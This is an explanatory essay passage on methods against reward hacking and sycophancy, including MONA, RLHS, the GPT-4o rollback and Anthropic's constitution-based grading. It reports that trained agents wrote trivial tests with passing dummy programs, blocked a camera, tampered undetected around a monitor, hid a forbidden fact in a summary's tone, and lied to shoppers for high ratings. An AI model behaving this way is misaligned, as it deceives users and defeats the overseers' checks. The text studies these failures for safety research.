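Suppose Anna's agent first writes the checklist that a mechanic will use, then picks a car and earns a reward equal to the share of checks the car passes. Anna rates a thorough checklist 0.8 and a short, easy one 0.6. The agent can find a car that passes 60% of the thorough checks or all of the easy ones. With no discount for later rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning compares these totals:

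$$\text{thorough: } 0.8+0.6=1.4 \qquad \text{easy: } 0.6+1.0=1.6$$

The agent writes the easy checklist. Under MONA, however, the agent's only reward for the checklist is Anna's rating of it, so it writes the thorough one and then looks for the best car it can. This works even if Anna doesn't realise that the easy checklist is part of a trick, as long as she likes it a little less than the thorough one.

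Farquhar and colleagues call the trick multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps that work only together. Rating every step doesn't prevent it, since the ordinary agent received the same ratings of 0.8 and 0.6. Unlike ordinary training, MONA doesn't let the reward for a later step reinforce an earlier one.

### What the agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues proved a theorem about this using a causal diagram with arrows from actions to situations and from situations to rewards. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training maximises.

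Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, they run only through the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval, so Anna's agent gains nothing by writing the checklist in a way that makes its own later task easier.

Training still rewards approval, so the agent gains by making a bad action look good to the overseer. A single action that manipulates her, like HACK in Christiano's exchange with Wei Dai, could still earn a high reward. The theorem also concerns what training rewards, which doesn't determine what the agent will do. Steps that individually look best to the overseer might happen to set up a reward hack, or the model might have picked up goals that training never rewarded.

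### An agent that writes its own tests

The main experiment resembles the checklist example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem and wrote ten test cases for it. It then wrote a program, which earned a reward for the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. A separate, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash had already scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered.

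The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They trained it ten times with each method, using different random seeds and the same feedback for both methods.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but it wrote worse programs, as judged by high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

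In the transcripts, both versions were writing better code after 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of words, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences and a string of spaces. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The length penalty probably encouraged this, since returning the list takes less code than sorting it. Later, it often repeated one test and wrote a program that always gave the same answer.

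The model that scored the tests was a poorly informed overseer, because it didn't account for coverage and could give full marks to ten copies of one correct test. MONA's agent still wrote better tests, but its reward didn't favour varied tests, so MONA seems mainly to have preserved the agent's existing tendencies. If the agent had already tended to write trivial tests, this overseer's scores would have done little to change that.

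MONA also has no effect on cheating that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues report in the blog post that the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this, because such programs are long.

### Blocking the camera

Two steps are too few to show what happens as an agent plans further ahead, so the researchers also used a small simulated world. An agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. It can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both into the hole. The reward for the second box would offset the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so cheating gives a higher total reward whenever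 there is time for it.

Farquhar and colleagues set the approval by calculating how well an agent that behaved as intended could expect to do from each position. An agent that looked only one step ahead and received this approval pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that looked further ahead began to block the camera.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The one-step agent failed more often, but even with large errors, some planning horizon was long enough for the agent to do the task and too short for it to learn to cheat. When cheating required more boxes, longer horizons were safe. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest undiscovered trick takes.

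Another test started with an agent that always cheated, and MONA trained it to stop. So MONA can correct an agent that already cheats, as well as keep one from discovering the trick. But the approval here came from a calculation that already contained the right behaviour, so the overseer understood the task almost perfectly.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this ideal overseer with a learned one. Heath trained one model to predict whether an action was part of intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was part of cheating, then used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. By comparison, in the data released with the original experiment, a neural network trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time, while one trained by ordinary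 reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time.

This run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. That would also make the encouraging result weaker evidence, because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has had little chance to learn to cheat.

### The price of foresight

MONA doesn't reward strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, however good they are. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have been very unlikely to produce the AlphaGo move that Leike and colleagues admired in 2018.

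This is close to the limit that Christiano accepted in 2014, but the agent can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the reward an expert would expect to earn after the action, MONA's agent does at least as well as the expert. It can compare all the available actions and take the one that leaves the expert best placed, even if the expert would have chosen a different one. If approval instead reflects acting optimally from then on, the agent acts optimally. Both results assume perfect training and measure success by the reward, which may be wrong.

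The method also requires steps small enough for the overseer to judge. A developer could count a week's work as one step, but the overseer would then have to spot every trick in it. For agents far more capable than people, safe steps might have to be very short.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. In 2025 they thought developers could usually detect reward hacking and correct the reward before serious harm occurred, so better monitoring should come first. They would consider MONA where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. Using a monitor's verdict as a reward can teach an agent to evade the monitor. In their apple-collecting experiments, Uesato and colleagues added a detector to the reward after it had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move its two blocks a little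 at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Finally, MONA does not prevent sycophancy or other failures that take a single step. Standard RLHF for chatbots is already short-sighted in MONA's sense because it rewards each response on its own, and a flattering answer is rewarded immediately.

### When the adviser shapes the forecast

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a failure of this kind. People often rate advice before acting on it, so they have to predict how it will turn out. The adviser can raise its rating by making them too optimistic.

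The paper compares two ways to value a conversation:

$$\text{foresight: }\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]\qquad\quad \text{hindsight: }\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what she does next, and $s$ is the state of the world. $U(s,z)$ is the benefit she can expect if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on $z$. The foresight value averages this benefit over her beliefs $b$, which the adviser has influenced. The hindsight value instead uses the probabilities given by a separate world model, $P^W$, which never receives the conversation as input.

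Suppose Anna needs a car with a boot that will hold the pram, and none of the cars on offer has one. A suitable car is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. An honest assistant tells her to keep looking and earns 0. A dishonest one says the estate's boot is big enough, and she is 90% sure it is right:

$$\text{foresight: } 0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8 \qquad \text{hindsight: } -1$$

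Ratings given at the end of the conversation reward the lie, and ratings given after she has tried to load the pram punish it.

Waiting for real results would be slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate the results instead. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, and a language model simulates what happens next. The rater sees the simulated result before judging the conversation. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant can't increase its reward by causing them.

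It may have to run for a long time, however. Liang and colleagues proved that if the rater sees only the next $N$ steps, the estimated difference in benefit between two courses of action can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. Suppose a car gives Anna between 0 and 1 unit of benefit a month, and each month counts for 10% less than the month before, so the most she can gain in total is 10. After 10 months of results the possible error is still about 3.1, and after 50 months it is below 0.05. She would learn about the pram on the first day, but water damage might take years to show.

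### Shopping for a television

Liang and colleagues tested the method on assistants that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each user had three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see all these details, but the user had to ask for them. The assistants were small language models from Meta's Llama family. A larger Llama model served as the users, the raters and the world model, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons per task.

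The researchers scored each decision by its real benefit to the user. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the user's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

They then recruited 200 people to try two versions of a shopping assistant. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked the assistant questions and decided whether to buy. Participants then rated the assistant, and buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. These choices gave the regret rate.

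| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated users: real benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: first rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something unsuitable, yet their satisfaction was near the top of the scale. In one case, none of the televisions on offer had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none did.

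When the small assistant model also served as the world model, the simulated users' benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports the claim that a rough simulation is good enough. Honesty also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On tests for invented information, the model scored 0.44 before training, 0.50 after training only on shopping with hindsight ratings, and 0.43 after training only on shopping with immediate ratings.

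The human study's most useful result for judging approval is that people first rated the assistants almost equally, right after talking to them, although one was far more likely to mislead them. But people only tested the finished assistants, and a language model provided the ratings used in training. The outcome also depended on a single indisputable fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

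### When results bring reward hacking back

Farquhar and colleagues cite *RLHS* but disagree with its remedy. They would keep foresight approval and use other methods, such as scalable oversight, to deal with flattering falsehoods. They think this will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities, partly because of a third experiment.

In that experiment, a model summarised an application and then made a decision using only the summary. The summary was supposed to omit a fact that should not affect the decision, although using the fact would have raised the score. With MONA and a rater who judged the summary itself, the model's decisions didn't depend on the fact. The researchers then based approval on results. A second model, which training did not change, made a decision from each summary, and the summary received that decision's score. The first model soon learned to convey the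 forbidden fact through the summary's tone, which influenced the second model's decisions.

The paper therefore ranks ways of forming approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the task herself. She can allow the agent more freedom by estimating how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right choice. She could also consult a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, but traders might foresee a high score without mentioning that the agent would get it by cheating. Simulations depend more on results, because the overseer or an AI finishes the task in simulation and approval depends on the outcome. If she waits for the real result and rewards that, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

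Simulated hindsight is towards the risky end of this ranking. *RLHS* protects it by hiding the conversation from the world model, so a false claim about a television can't improve the simulated television. But the conversation still affects what the user buys, as advice has to. The summaries affected the score in the same way, by changing the second model's decision. The score was accurate, but the designers objected to how the model had obtained it. Hiding the summary from whatever calculated the score would have changed nothing.

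### Which kind of rating to trust

Hindsight works well when the result reveals facts that the agent can't alter and that settle whether the action was good. Forecasting meets these conditions especially clearly. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict real events, hides from it everything that became known after the forecast date, and rewards it according to what happened. The outcome adds new evidence, whereas a language model acting as judge would only reassess the information the forecaster already had. The forecaster is also rarely able to change the event it predicts.

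Judging by foresight is safer when the agent can influence how the result looks, or can get a good-looking result by means the rater would reject. If Anna rates her car maintenance agent by each month's results, she rewards it for hiding faults. If she instead has to approve each step in advance, and the agent describes the steps honestly, she will refuse to let it wipe a fault code.

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues published in 2020, has features of both methods. As in MONA, the rater judges an action by its expected long-term value, and training optimizes only one step ahead. Like *RLHS*, it separates the rating from something the agent can influence, here the action the agent carries out.

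Their experiments show that short-sightedness alone doesn't prevent tampering. The agent that sought immediate approval for its own actions didn't go looking for the blocks that stored its score, but it tampered with them when it came across them on the way to an apple. Asking for approval of a separate action removed most of that incentive. This wouldn't help a rater who believed a false description of the action she was judging, and Farquhar and colleagues note that the method rests on stronger assumptions than their own method does.

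A compromise is to show the overseer a little of what happened. In the blog comments, a member of the MONA team recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thinks this is safe and would prevent many simple mistakes. The overseer would still have to predict everything after that.

In the television example, a rater who had the product details would have caught the lie as soon as the conversation ended, without seeing the outcome. Those details included the resolution, and the assistant had them but the user didn't. Liang and colleagues compared ratings with and without outcomes, so their results don't show whether giving raters the product details would have worked as well. If so, informed foresight approval could have been enough in their experiments. Hindsight adds more when neither the rater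 nor the agent could have known the decisive fact in advance.

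## User ratings and written principles in deployed assistants, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts OpenAI published. One change in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

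### The GPT-4o update

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

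OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

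A thumbs-up is elicited approval based on very little guidance or information. The user knows more about her own life than a contractor would, but she rates the answer without the written guidelines that InstructGPT's labelers followed, and often before she has acted on it.

Suppose Anna tells ChatGPT that she is about to spend her savings on the blue estate without an inspection. One possible answer advises her to get the car inspected, and another congratulates her on a great choice. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer still wins:

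$$\text{honest: } 0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.5=0.71$$

$$\text{flattering: } 0.7\times 0.4+0.3\times 0.9=0.55$$

Now suppose a second change adds another signal with a weight of 25%, which also scores the answers 0.5 and 0.9. That change would be harmless alone, but the two together leave the primary signal with only 45% of the total:

$$\text{honest: } 0.45\times 0.8+0.55\times 0.5=0.635$$

$$\text{flattering: } 0.45\times 0.4+0.55\times 0.9=0.675$$

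OpenAI does not give the real weights in either account, and its other changes were of different kinds, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. But the company described the same pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial individually and the combination may have tipped the balance.

### What the tests measured

Before the launch, the model generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although some of its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

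Some expert testers on OpenAI's staff who tried the model by hand warned that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly raise sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and a successful trial, and launched the model. It later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The expert testers had spent a lot of time with the model and were judging it against the Model Spec, which they knew well, so their approval was better informed than that of the users in the trial.

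The episode provides less evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, and it wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. To measure the ratings' effect, it would have had to train the same update without them. The evidence that approval failed as a test is more direct, since users in the trial approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew within days of its release.

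Christiano predicted in 2014 that approval-directed agents would "fail gracefully", and this failure was graceful in that OpenAI noticed it quickly and could reverse it. But he expected a careless overseer to produce a lackadaisical agent, whereas OpenAI's model became more eager to please. A smaller increase in flattery might have lasted much longer.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to testing by hand and to let some volunteers try certain models early. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily and let people choose among several default personalities. Those two remedies still rely on users' approval, on the assumption that it becomes more reliable over a longer period or when people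 have a choice.

### Ratings and regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of conversations with the company's AI assistant, Claude, offers some evidence on how users' ratings compare with their later views. The researchers called a conversation disempowering if it left a person with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that weren't authentically their own, or acting against their values. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Examples include Claude confirming a persecution theory, calling someone's partner "toxic", or writing every message a user sends to a romantic interest.

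Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had filtered out those with little relevance. On a test set, more than 95% of its classifications were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient because the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe".

Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. In most conversations that risked distorting beliefs, Claude validated what the user already thought, and it seldom invented falsehoods. Users generally asked for the verdicts and scripts Claude gave them.

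To see what people thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations:

| What Claude may have distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that the harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
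| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Ratings stayed high when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Some of these people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most said they still believed. They had experienced some of the consequences without learning that the belief was false. Later approval is therefore no better informed unless the rater learns the decisive facts, as in *RLHS*, where buyers found out whether their purchase met their requirement.

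The low ratings in the other two rows follow partly from how the researchers identified harm. They often relied on expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and someone who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. A user who followed the same kind of advice and was happy with it would probably not count as harmed. The table also compares different conversations, so it can't show how often one person's approval turned into regret. People choose which conversations to rate, and they are more likely to rate notably good or bad ones.

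The researchers also did not know how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, but their results show that a thumbs-up is no sign that a conversation was free of these risks. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, in which case some people might still approve after thinking it over.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour the same behaviour. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. They then took random subsets of different sizes and picked the answer in each that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Disempowering answers would be picked more often from larger subsets if the reward model favoured them, and less often if it penalised them.

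Their share barely changed. This reward model hadn't learned the strong preference one might expect from raw thumbs ratings, but selecting answers by its scores didn't help remove the problem.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can test the effect of sycophancy more directly by assigning people to different versions of an assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

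The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. After eight exchanges, people whose actions were endorsed rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and 10% lower on willingness to make amends. They also rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions.

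In another experiment, 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read advice that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Telling users they are talking to an AI may therefore do little to make their approval better informed.

The live experiment compared two extremes. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one version of the assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of an assistant that condemned people whatever they had done. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took supposedly neutral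 replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later made this comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They created a neutral assistant by having a second AI step remove validating language from GPT-4o's replies. In their main experiment, they divided 1,364 people among a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, and no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could be harmful.

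People who used the sycophantic assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one. They felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in time spent with other people or in intellectual humility.

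In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants didn't blame the other person in a conflict more after a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant than after one with the neutral assistant. They also weren't worse at considering that person's perspective. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the condemning assistant, which could have pushed people towards apologizing. The two teams asked about different attitudes, though, so their results don't directly conflict.

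These findings cast doubt on both remedies in OpenAI's first account. The sycophantic assistant kept its advantage in ratings after three weeks of use, so rewarding satisfaction over several weeks could still favour flattery. It also kept its advantage when users could choose. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three assistants, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

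Someone who wants comfort and chooses the assistant that provides it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Her approval is uninformed only if she would change her mind on learning something, such as the assistant's possible effect on her satisfaction with friends. Both teams compared ratings with effects they considered harmful, so their results don't show how many participants would have withdrawn their approval after learning of those effects.

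### Written principles as a reward

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update, so a written principle was not enough to prevent it. OpenAI said it starts with the principles in the Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply them. Users' quick reactions therefore influence how the principles are applied. If the principles call for an assistant to be both supportive and honest, but users reward only support, training on their ratings will shift the balance toward support.

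OpenAI also considered agreement with the Model Spec when choosing reward signals, so the document had a role in training. But the other signals could outweigh it, and no launch test checked this principle. OpenAI wrote that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" and that they need strong tests behind them.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) published in January. Its credited authors include several Claude models. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and it has final authority over the company's other guidance and training on that subject.

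The constitution's treatment of reliance restores something close to considered approval, since reliance is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. On reflection, Anna might be glad to have Claude write all her emails to garages. She might feel differently if she noticed that she no longer settled an argument with her sister without asking Claude who was right. She could have given every answer a thumbs-up in both cases, so her ratings might not show which kind of reliance she would endorse.

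Anthropic has also used the constitution to produce a training signal. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answers and 9% when they didn't. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships.

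Anthropic's researchers used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships, including some in which the user criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two responses to each situation, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. The reward therefore came from an AI applying written principles rather than from a thumbs rating by the user who was pushing back.

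The researchers tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, as though the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Claude Mythos Preview, also improved on personal guidance in general.

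In one example, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its verdict under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The improvement can't be credited to the new training data alone, because much else changes between versions of Claude, and Anthropic didn't claim otherwise. Its results show that sycophancy fell in its spring 2026 models but didn't disappear. The 9% figure and the test results are different measurements, because the 9% comes from ordinary conversations, while the test used conversations chosen because Claude had already failed in them.

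### What an AI grader can know

A constitution, like InstructGPT's guidelines, gives a grader more information about standards than about facts. This is enough to recognise some kinds of sycophancy. Suppose Anna tells Claude that her partner criticised her for buying the blue estate, and she asks whether he is manipulating her. If Claude replies that he definitely is, a grader can see, without knowing what the partner really said, that Claude reached a confident verdict after hearing one side. But if Claude gives a careful answer that misjudges the partner, the conversation may contain nothing that reveals the mistake.

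In an artificial conversation, designers could also write the partner's side of the story and show it only to the grader. The grader would then know something that Claude and the imaginary user didn't, much as McAleese and colleagues' contractors knew where they had planted bugs. Anthropic's post describes grading against the constitution but doesn't mention giving the grader extra facts.

A grader from the same family as the model it judges has probably learned many of the same things, which helps meet the requirement that an overseer know what the agent knows, but it may also have learned the same mistakes. Claude graded the responses in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the automatic grader in the later analysis. If both overlooked some subtle form of flattery, training could reinforce it while the measured rate of sycophancy fell. The user trial of GPT-4o had a similar weakness. Anthropic's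 researchers reduced the risk somewhat in their analysis by checking a small subset of the classifications by hand, with users' permission.

Graders can also reward answers that only appear to follow a principle. Sharma and colleagues found that their own AI grader sometimes classified identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". Other inconsistencies had no apparent cause. A model trained on these grades could learn to tell Anna to leave her partner and then add that the decision was hers.

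Even an accurate grader would apply principles that Anthropic chose, which may differ from those Anna would endorse on reflection. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for theirs can disempower them even if it means well. The constitution partly addresses this by including respect for users' autonomy among its principles. But the grader still has to guess what a user would endorse, usually from a single conversation, and the user never gets to see or correct the grade.

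The guess would be easier to check if developers asked people again later. Anthropic has suggested using its interviewing tool, Anthropic Interviewer, to ask people what happened after they received guidance from Claude. Their answers could show which advice they still endorsed after acting on it, although someone who had adopted a false belief might still rate the advice highly.
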